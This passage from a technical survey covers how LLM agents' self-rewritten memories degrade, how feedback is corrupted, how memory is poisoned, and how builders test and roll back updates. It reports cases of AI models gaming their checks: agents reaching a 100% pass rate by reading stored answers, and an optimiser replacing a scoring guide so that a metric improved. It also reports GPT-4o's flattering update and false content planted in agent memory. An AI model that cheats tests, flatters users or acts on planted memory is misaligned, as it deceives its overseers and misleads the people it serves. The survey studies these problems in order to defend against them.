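Their testbed, ARC-AGI Stream, generates grid puzzles similar to those in Continual-ARC. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring the objects or mirroring them. The model sees example grids and writes a Python function that makes the change. Puzzles with the same selection rule form a family. Since the researchers know each puzzle's family and have a correct solution, they can tell when a bad lesson comes from the rewriting rather than from a bad episode.

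The experiment compares two ways of building a memory from the same episodes. In the one-pass condition, the model reads all the episodes together and writes its lessons once. In the streamed condition, it receives them in batches, sometimes of a single puzzle, and revises its memory after each batch. Streaming is closer to real use, where an agent can't wait for all its experience before it starts learning.

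The most striking result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved every time without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions to these same puzzles, had it write lessons from them, and tested it on them again. With the one-pass memory it stayed at or near 100%. After ten rounds of streamed updates it solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract says that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but in the results 54% is the share it solved.)

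The starting figure of 100% probably exaggerates the fall. If researchers select puzzles that a model has already solved, they will include some it solved by luck. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, average accuracy was 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the streamed one, a gap of 14 points instead of nearly 50.

They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

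| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The selection guaranteed that the model would solve all 33 puzzles at least once without memory, and it may have raised the 58.5% slightly. It can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both scores come from runs with a memory. The first round also had a large effect that doesn't show in the average. In a typical run, the agent solved about 18 puzzles, all from the same group of 22. The memory had made it more reliable on those 22, which it solved about 83% of the time, but had left it unable to solve the other 11 in any run.

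Other benchmarks show a similar rise and fall. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after 8 examples but only 0.20 after 128, the same score as an agent with no memory.

The damage from repeated rewriting is all in the memory's text. The model's weights never change, so this isn't catastrophic forgetting. Damage to text is also easier to study, because researchers can change one part of the update at a time.

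### Which part of an update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 process 400 puzzles with their correct solutions, one at a time, and then solve 50 new puzzles from the same families. They varied whether the model could see its old lessons during an update and what it could do to them.

| What an update could do | Old lessons visible? | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | Yes | 43.2% |
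| Add lessons only | Yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | Yes | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only | No | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes, write no lessons | Not applicable | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%. The clearest evidence against editing is that accuracy fell from 64.0% to 43.2% when the only change was letting the model edit existing lessons. Deletion seems to help, because accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.0% when the model could remove lessons as well as add them. Seeing the old lessons seems to hurt, since accuracy rose from 50.0% to 70.0% when the program hid them, perhaps because early mistakes no longer influenced later lessons.

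The researchers attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns an episode into a lesson. But much of the gap may come from replacing code with prose. The raw episodes contained working code, and when the researchers stored them as ordinary prose, the score was 70.4%.

The differences are also uncertain. The first and last scores in the table are averages over ten runs, but the paper gives no spread for the three in between. With 50 puzzles, chance could easily change a score by 7 points, so the difference between 43.2% and 50.0% means little.

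Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical remedy either. With batches of eight puzzles, it no longer helped. The model also couldn't see which lessons it had already written, so the memory grew until it overflowed the context window. Letting the model delete lessons but not edit them still worked well with these batches, scoring 66.0%, compared with 56.0% when the model could only add lessons.

One harmful entry can outweigh several good ones, which may be why deleting entries is useful. A WebShop memory contained eight workflows, one of which was to keep moving to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". With all eight in context, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 421 times over 50 shopping tasks and completed 7 of them correctly. After the researchers removed that workflow, the model turned the page 181 times and completed 14 correctly. A single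 run of 50 tasks can't establish the size of the benefit, but the fall in page-turning makes it fairly clear why the model did better.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The first reason is that the model can group unlike cases. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, updating its memory after each one. It ended with a single entry, an instruction to "choose the largest as a frame", erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The model then tried a new puzzle whose correct rule was to erase every object of one colour. It followed the entry, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. The same model passed all ten without a memory.

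GPT-5.4 could distinguish the families when it had enough time and didn't have to write a lesson at every step. In a run where it could keep raw episodes, it stored examples of all six, but only after 71 steps and 568 puzzles. An agent that has to write lessons from the first eight puzzles has much less evidence.

A rewrite can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good pieces of advice from 768 successful episodes, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. After 20 updates, the memory correctly listed the desk lamp for tasks that involve examining an object under a light. After 200, 21 of its 38 entries contained the instruction "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching," although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. Specific advice about how cooling an object differs from heating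 it had disappeared. Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 tasks with this memory, compared with 41 with the original advice and 19 with none. A builder who uses a cheap model to maintain notes written by a better one takes the same risk.

The third problem is overfitting, where a lesson describes the examples instead of what they have in common. One entry from an ACE run on ALFWorld was an instruction to turn on the lamp and finish with "take vase from desk" if the vase was on the desk. This can't help an agent that has to examine a CD on a shelf. A narrow stream of tasks makes overfitting more likely. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

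Repeated rewriting can also make a lesson too vague. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times after seeing one task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver would have had to work out which attribute mattered.

An entry's score may hide such changes. ExpeL lets the model vote for useful insights, and an edit counts as a vote. In one run, the top entry began as specific advice about examining one object with another, became a general planning tip, and ended as little more than advice to take actions that advance the current goal. It had 99 votes by then, but most were for earlier versions.

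### Errors that survive contrary evidence

An agent that rewrites a running summary uses its previous summary as evidence, so a false statement can survive only because the model copies it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls the persistence of such errors self-consistency bias.

In one example from a simulated science task, the agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, although each observation showed an empty pot. The location later became wrong again. The claim about the pot eventually grew vague and disappeared, but the model never recorded that the pot was empty.

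By Bayes' rule, one clear look into the pot should have been enough to settle the question. But Choi and colleagues chose this episode after seeing it, and the agent used a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the example shows that the error can happen, but not how often. Lidayan and colleagues also saw larger models carry mistakes forward when the models had only a written belief to work from.

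Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the memory through training. Teaching the model to predict a reward label from its internal state raised its score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, and its success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 92.5% to 95.5%. Penalising it for reacting too strongly to changes in the incoming memory helped almost as much. However, the model used the same weights to write the memory and to choose actions, and they did not count persistent errors before and after training, so the higher scores may have come from better actions rather than more accurate memories.

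Rewriting can also turn a possibility into a fact. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks stored memories through repeated consolidation and reports growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. In one case, a person's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. When the researchers replaced a correct memory with a distorted one, three models failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often. Removing a correct memory did about as much harm on questions that depended on it.

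### Frontier agents that manage their own memory

The methods above mostly follow fixed procedures, so a strong model with full control over its notes might avoid these problems. Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory. They gave each of four models its maximum reasoning budget and measured its accuracy on 50 puzzles at several points.

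| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. But the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one, even if nothing has changed, and GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. Between them, Claude Sonnet 5 gained four puzzles, GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and the other two each lost five. These results show that control over the memory doesn't reliably prevent decline, but they don't show that decline always cancels the benefit.

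In a test of seven published memory systems, including ACE, Mem0 and Dynamic Cheatsheet, each declined from its peak in at least one setting. On WebShop, the declines ranged from 6 to 21 points with GPT-5.4-mini but were below 8 points with Claude Sonnet 5, so a stronger model may reduce the decline.

Context length doesn't seem to cause the decline. Raw episodes take up more space than lessons, yet they produced better results. And extending the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

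Part of the harm comes from how heavily the agent relies on its notes. When a program called GEPA was used to search for a better prompt for an agent with a damaged memory, the agent's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt told the agent to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to study the examples first.

### Whether other researchers find the same

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the ARC-AGI Stream experiments. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), restates the finding and advises against requiring lessons to replace episodes.

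The closest independent test is by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They updated agents' memories over ten rounds and tested them on new tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations:

| What the agent kept | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and episodes | 49.3% |
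| Episodes | 53.5% |
| Episodes, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Episodes worked better than lessons in seven of the nine combinations, which supports part of the earlier finding. But lessons worked better than no memory in all nine, so this experiment gives no evidence that rewriting is worse than having no memory. Adding lessons to episodes lowered the average, perhaps because both had to fit in the limited context.

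The best method, Anti-Persistence, uses past results to decide how to use the retrieved episodes. The agent can read them directly, extract a pattern of actions, write a plan or list mistakes to avoid. It discards this guidance after the task, so later edits can't build on a bad lesson. An error may still return, because a false rule can lead the agent to act wrongly and the program stores the resulting episode. Even after the rule is deleted, the model may infer it again from that episode.

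Rewriting worked better in a study of a newer model. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 read about 130,000 tokens of conversation a day for ten simulated days and revise its memory each night. The final memory could hold 117,000 tokens, about 9% of what the model had read. Using this memory, the model correctly answered 76% of questions about the conversations, compared with 14% for a version that kept only the most recent messages. Accuracy showed no downward trend for older information. The model also applied what it had learned about users to new tasks far more often than the other version did.

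Zou's experiment differs from ARC-AGI Stream in several ways that could explain the better result. The model made ten updates instead of 400, saw a full day's conversation each time, and mostly had to preserve facts about people rather than infer general rules. The experiment shows that a good model can revise a memory several times without it getting steadily worse, which fits Anthropic's finding that its newer models keep better notes. It doesn't show that rewriting is better than keeping episodes, because the comparison excluded an agent that could search the full transcripts.

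Even this model had trouble with plausible errors. Zou changed details in 40% of the messages before each nightly update. On questions where some messages containing the answer were wrong but at least one was still right, the agent answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% when it had the original messages. It had often stored the wrong version as fact, though it usually recognised passages from *Moby-Dick* inserted into the conversation and left them out.

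### Keeping the episodes, and what that costs

The most direct remedy is to keep the episodes, so the evidence is still available for later updates. In four repeats on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, Zhang and colleagues found an average success rate of 91.1% when they placed past episodes in the context. ACE reached 75.3%, Agent Workflow Memory 69.0% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 57.1%, while the agent without memory scored 51.6%. Each episode was a summary of one attempt, not a complete transcript, so some compression was harmless as long as the model didn't merge attempts. Results on AppWorld were mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored 74% there, compared with 66% for the episodes.

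A builder can also have the model consolidate less often. On ARC-AGI Stream, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when the model had to update its lessons after each puzzle and 59.0% when it updated them after every 32. A larger batch provides more evidence about which puzzles belong together. Letting the model decide when to consolidate gave no consistent advantage over forcing it to, which suggests that the episodes matter more than the model's choice of when to consolidate.

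Grouping by task helps for the same reason. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a single shared memory accumulated overgeneral entries about five times as fast as separate memories for each task, with a language model classifying the entries. The booking agent, for example, would draw its lessons about hotel searches only from hotel searches.

Agents still need to condense their experience eventually. At the rate of Zou's simulated conversations, an agent would fill a million-token context window in eight days. After that, it has to search its records, and duplicates can crowd out other useful results, as Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), who build memory for IBM's agents, describe in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*. Five tasks might each teach an agent the same lesson about reading results page by page, and a search would then return five copies of that lesson and miss a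 different one the agent also needs.

Their system merges two lessons only when following either would have the same effect. It records how many lessons went into each entry and checks that the counts add up to the original total. On AppWorld, this reduced 290 lessons from DeepSeek-V3.2 to 191, of which 144 came from a single episode. With all 191 in its context, the model completed 89.3% of tasks, up from 79.8% without memory. An earlier version had condensed the lessons into 12 well-written rules, which raised the score only to 82.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from rare lessons that a summariser would drop as unimportant.

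A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, could not use so many entries well. Its score rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its own entries, and to 55.4% with about 29 that the program selected for each task. The last two scores differ by seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat a difference of under about five as noise. They found that around 32 of the 168 tasks could change outcome between two identical runs.

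Other systems check each rewrite before accepting it. *MEMOIR* (2026) merges entries only if a panel of models finds that the result preserves the evidence needed to answer questions. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to avoid omissions, distortions and inventions when it updates a memory. The trained model's updates had a major omission 8.08% of the time and a distortion 0.14% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. That was better than the alternatives tested, but if omissions are independent, a series of ten updates still has a 57% chance of containing at least one major omission.

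Careful merging also can't correct a lesson that was wrong from the start. One of the IBM system's best-supported entries was an instruction to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Many episodes had produced this advice, and its high count made it look reliable. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the entry by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. They would not let such a memory update itself unattended without some signal of whether its entries are correct or out of date.

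## Handling bad feedback, reproducing results and undoing updates

An agent can record, merge and retrieve its lessons correctly and still learn something false because the feedback was wrong. Users may approve bad work, a grader may mark a failure as a success, and an outsider may plant false content. No filter catches every case, so builders also need a way to detect and undo bad updates.

### When users reward the wrong answer

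On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

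For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.84 against 0.74. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.80 against 0.75, and training pushes the model towards it.

The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI trusted the positive results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

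OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was faster, but only restoring the old weights removed the cause.

This was a batch update, not online learning. OpenAI trained and tested a new version, then released it to everyone, and its weights did not change while people used it. The case still matters for online learning because an agent that updates itself from users' approval is under the same pressure, possibly with nobody reviewing each change.

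### Graders that share the agent's mistakes

Random grading errors did little harm to ReasoningBank, but errors that favour particular mistakes can build up. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store each episode with a score from a language model. The model tended to score wrong episodes too high, and among these the agents relied most on the ones with the most inflated scores.

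Suppose a program retrieves a memory with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the memory's stored score and T controls how strongly the program favours high scores. The store holds nine correct memories with a score of 1 and one wrong memory, and T is 0.5. If the wrong memory is stored with its true score of 0, the program picks it 1.5% of the time. If the grader mistakenly gave it 0.8, the program picks it 6.9% of the time. Searching by similarity alone removes this effect, but an agent that sees the inflated score next to the memory may still rely too heavily on that memory.

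A stronger grader did not solve the problem, because its errors were correlated with the original ones. A useful check has to make its mistakes in different cases from the agent, as running the code or looking up a fact often does. On BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model writes database queries, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% when the program used an independent signal to lower inflated scores. Self-grading therefore reduced the benefit of memory in this test but did not eliminate it.

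Human labels can mislead an agent too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running programs that rewrite their own prompts, mostly for contract review. When a loading fault reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match the corrupted labels.

In another case, the optimiser was supposed to improve a model that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the model's output and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program accepted the ruined prompt. Searching for higher scores can lead an optimiser to prompts that trigger grading faults, so a fault that affects few ordinary attempts may still determine what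 the system learns.

### Planted content and limits on sources

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. Filtering the current prompt can't remove content the agent has already stored, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions.

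One defence is to limit how far a source can move a belief. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, gives each observation a reliability r, the probability of that report if it is true. With two possible values, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the reported value by

r / (1 − r).

Suppose the booking agent is 95% sure that the hotel search takes the day first, so the odds of "month first" are 1 to 19. It then reads a confident statement on an unknown web page that the format is month first. If the agent gives such statements a reliability of 0.96, this one multiplies the odds by 24 and raises the probability of "month first" to 56%. A second one raises it to 97%. If the agent gives them a reliability of 0.5, each multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of them leaves the belief unchanged.

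Singh sets the reliability to the lower of two ratings, one for the source and one for the wording:

r = min(source rating, wording rating).

Hedged wording can lower a trusted source's rating, but a distrusted source can't raise its rating by sounding confident. Wording alone is a poor guide because the author controls it. In Singh's test, false statements written to sound authoritative received an average rating of 0.96.

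In a simulation, four trusted observations supported a true belief, and a source rated 0.2 then supplied up to 50 false ones. With the cap in place, the false observations never changed the belief. A memory that accepted the latest value changed after one false observation, and a memory that followed the majority had changed by the tenth. The cap worked for source ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With more than two possible values, the formula's break-even point falls to 1/n for n equally plausible alternatives, so the cap would have to be lower too.

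The cap also blocks true corrections. When a reliable source had a rating of only 0.3, accuracy in Singh's tests fell from 100% to 54%. The formula makes this worse than necessary, because a report from a source rated below 0.5 counts as evidence against what it claims. With a minimum multiplier of 1, the agent would ignore such reports instead, but it would still miss the true corrections in them.

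The rating also has to stay with the content as it passes through every tool and summary. In the simulation, the defence failed completely when false content took on the rating of a trusted tool that had passed it along. Singh shows that tracing content to its origin would restore the protection, but has not built a system that does this. Singh also assumed in the experiments that every source already had a correct rating.

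Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, limit the influence of each argument instead. Their program, built for simulated debates, computes the log of the odds as

L = Σ p × ln(1 + s × u),

where p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, s is its strength from 0 to 1, and u is how readily the agent accepts new evidence. If u is at most 1, a single argument can no more than double or halve the odds. The program also counts only the stronger of two near-identical arguments on the same side, so repetition adds little. It recalculates L from the active records each time, so archiving a record removes its influence on the belief.

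### When weighting evidence by reliability helps

Weighting evidence is useful only when the evidence conflicts and some sources are better than others. Singh first tested Bayesian updating on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations often used to compare memory systems. Replacing it with a rule that kept the latest value made almost no difference. When a model graded the answers, accuracy was 72.5% with the simple rule and 69.6% with Bayesian updating, and scores on a stricter word-matching measure were nearly identical. Most facts in these conversations appear once or change cleanly, and the program had treated every statement as equally reliable.

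Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which statements about a changing fact conflicted, and had a model estimate each statement's reliability from phrases such as "I think" or "confirmed". In the four types of scenario where confident statements were usually true, the results were:

| Method | Correct current value |
|---|---|
| Weighting by reliability | 100% |
| A language model reading every statement | 90% |
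| Keeping the latest value | 67% |
| Keeping the most frequent value | 46% |

In a fifth type of scenario, the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident. Reliability weighting got none of these right, while keeping the latest value got 42%. The benefit of weighting therefore depends on how often confidence goes with accuracy, which Singh fixed when writing the scenarios. That link may be weaker in real conversations. For an agent that can test its beliefs, the source of a statement and the result of an actual request are safer guides than the statement's tone.

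### Why two copies of the same agent diverge

Two copies of an agent can start with the same model, instructions and empty memory and still learn different things. One reason is sampling, which means the program usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. It tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature, running each ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. With one of the models, DeepSWE, two attempts at the same task typically diverged at the fifth token.

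DeepSWE's runs still diverged at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most likely token and every run should be identical. They only diverged later, typically at the 56th token, and scores varied about as much as before. In one example, two attempts matched for 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

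The remaining variation comes partly from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one gets the higher probability. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how busy the server is, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this.

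These differences can persist in an agent's memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, three times each on 12 groups of web tasks with GPT-5-mini. Compared with the same agent without memory, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 2.8 points without memory to 8.3 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of any one standard deviation, but the overall increase is fairly clear.

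Task order can affect an agent's score more than random variation does. WebArena's usual order starts with easy tasks, so an agent begins by learning mostly from successes. In that order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points lower. The agent learned from the benchmark's grades rather than a model's, so a noisy model grader can't explain the loss. But grading errors may still have contributed, because the benchmark sometimes marked a success as a failure, which led the agent to store false lessons.

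Other methods are less sensitive to task order. *EASE* (2026) tested its own method on 120 household tasks in six orders, and success ranged only from 54.2% to 57.5%, a difference of four tasks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) uses a program that predicts an agent's next step to save time. The best memory setting beat no memory in all three orders on all six benchmarks, although which setting was best sometimes changed.

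Lessons an agent stores early can influence the ones it learns later. In Ye and colleagues' map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load, and the agent then estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over a sphere's surface rather than the distance by road. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method as a strategy. Whether this happened in a given run depended on luck, but the earlier it happened, the more often the agent retrieved the strategy in later tasks.

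The agents also wrote advice to use programming interfaces, although they could only operate a browser. Describing the environment properly, adding failed actions and showing how each task was graded raised ReasoningBank's score in one shuffled task order from 49.8% to 52.7%. The agent without memory still did better, at 54.8%.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Because identical agents get different scores, an evaluator needs several runs to tell whether a new version is better. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed for each version is about

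n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the evaluator wants to detect a 5-point difference, n is 2 × 7.84 × 25/25 = 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs per version.

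| Difference to detect | Runs per version, if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 98 |

The formula slightly understates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because the evaluator also has to estimate σ. With only five runs of each version, the evaluator could detect only differences of about 10 points or more with the same reliability. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents without lasting memory on 500 tasks and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. At their middle value of 1.5, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per version.

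For an agent that learns, one run means the whole sequence of tasks, starting from the same initial memory. One bad early lesson may affect all the tasks after it, so a run of 100 tasks isn't 100 independent tests of the learning method. Reliable comparisons require repeating the whole sequence, which is expensive. A full run of CL-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the whole conversation in context cost $30.40, so 32 runs would cost about $970.

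Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The evaluator gives both versions the same tasks in the same order, takes the difference between their scores, and repeats this with other orders. A correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores halves the variance of their difference, so about eight pairs are enough instead of 16. Using several orders also guards against a result that depends on one favourable order.

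### Checking an update before accepting it

A builder can keep a learning agent accountable with five practices:

1. Log every episode, including the feedback, the memory entries in the context, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools.
2. Save a numbered version of the memory store, and of any trained weights, before each update.
3. Run the proposed version on a fixed set of test tasks, with learning switched off, before putting it into use.
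4. Keep a frozen copy of the original agent and compare it with the current one on new tasks.
5. Return to the last good version if the agent gets worse.

Wahi's system applies a strict version of the third practice to changes in a prompt. If S is the current prompt and S ⊕ p is the prompt with change p, the program keeps the change only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

M is a set of mechanical checks, T is the reviewing model's judgment, and R is the pass rate on the tasks used for improvement. The reviewing model's approval can't override a failed mechanical check. No component can both propose a change and apply it, so one faulty model can't complete a bad update alone.

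Noise in R weakens the last condition. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 2 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the program runs each version once, it will accept the harmful change 39% of the time. With 16 runs of each version, the chance falls to 13%. A learning agent proposes many changes, so small losses that pass the test can add up. This gradual decline is easier to see if the program compares each new version with the original frozen copy as well as with the previous version.

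The fixed tests should include several attempts at borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. If one of those cases fails after an update, the update may not be the cause.

The agent also must not learn from the tests. Wahi found agents that achieved a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true pass rate was 68%. Running the tests where the agent can't access the answers prevents this. Wahi also includes tasks that an agent can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence that it cheated. Another warning sign is a score that rises on the tasks used for improvement but not on a separate set withheld from the optimiser.

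An average can hide serious losses. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved agents' memories and skills after each update in simulated trading tasks and tested read-only copies on new episodes. Forgetting was concentrated in a minority of learning sequences. With one method, SkillOpt, the average loss was 0.53 higher on the benchmark's scale than for an agent that never learned, but the worst tenth averaged 5.2 higher. Builders should therefore check the worst results for each important skill as well as the overall mean.

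Lin and colleagues also found that the methods often proposed much better updates than the ones they selected. Better acceptance tests could therefore improve an agent as well as protect it from bad updates.

After an update goes live, the builder can also use the frozen copy to help find out why performance dropped. If the learning agent and the frozen copy both get worse at hotel bookings, the booking service has probably changed. If only the learning agent gets worse, its memory is more likely the cause. For tasks with real consequences, the builder should send each request to only one of the two, chosen at random, because sending it to both could produce two bookings.

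### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old memory file takes seconds, and loading an earlier adapter is almost as easy. But rollback also removes everything useful the agent has learned since that version. If the log contains the episodes, the builder can start from the last good version and repeat the learning without the bad ones. For weights, this means training again, because there is no simple way to remove one episode's effect from a trained adapter.

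Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring an agent's internal state, reversing a partly completed workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world. The last is the hardest. If a false belief about dates led the agent to book the wrong night, correcting the belief doesn't cancel the booking. The agent may be able to cancel it for a fee, but it can't unsend an email or make someone forget what it told them. A log that links each action to the entries that led to it at least gives the builder a list of bookings to check.

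Rolling back an agent's memory can cause new mistakes. Suppose the agent books a hotel on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the builder restores Monday's memory. The agent no longer remembers the booking and may make it again. It may also try to use a permission that the user withdrew on Tuesday. Records of completed actions and current permissions should therefore be kept separate from the memory that the builder rolls back.

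Lessons derived from a removed entry can remain too, unless the program has recorded which entry they came from and repairs them. Even if the program deletes them all, the agent may infer a false rule again from old episodes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang et al.) describes this risk. The builder should exclude the affected episodes from later learning, or mark them as the product of a mistake, but keep them for investigation.

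Checking normal answers is also a weak test of whether an error is gone. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors through two 7-billion-parameter models with memory and found that an error could disappear from normal answers but remain in the memory store, where a targeted question could bring it back. After a rollback, the builder should search the store for the false claim and ask questions that would expose it.

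### How much research covers undoing

Ding and colleagues collected 435 works on agents with lasting state and labelled each work with the operations it dealt with. A work could have several labels.

| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing information | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

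The survey found far more work on accumulating information than on governing or discarding it. These counts come from one collection and are not estimates for the whole field. A second person who labelled a sample agreed with the operation labels 82% of the time. The search specifically targeted work on rollback, deletion and permissions, which should have made those topics look more common than they are. The share of works covering auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed below 10%.

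The 27 works on rollback also combine all three kinds, and Ding and colleagues expect that few deal with effects outside the agent. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after a memory was corrupted, or what resources it took. A builder can measure how well recovery works for a particular agent by adding a known false entry to a test copy, running the copy for a while in a simulated service, rolling it back, and counting the wrong beliefs and actions that remain.

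## Why most deployed agents keep a fixed prompt

Most deployed agents have fixed weights. It is less clear that most also keep the text of their prompts fixed, and several widely used products do not. Some reasons for staying fixed apply to any kind of learning, while others apply only to training the weights.

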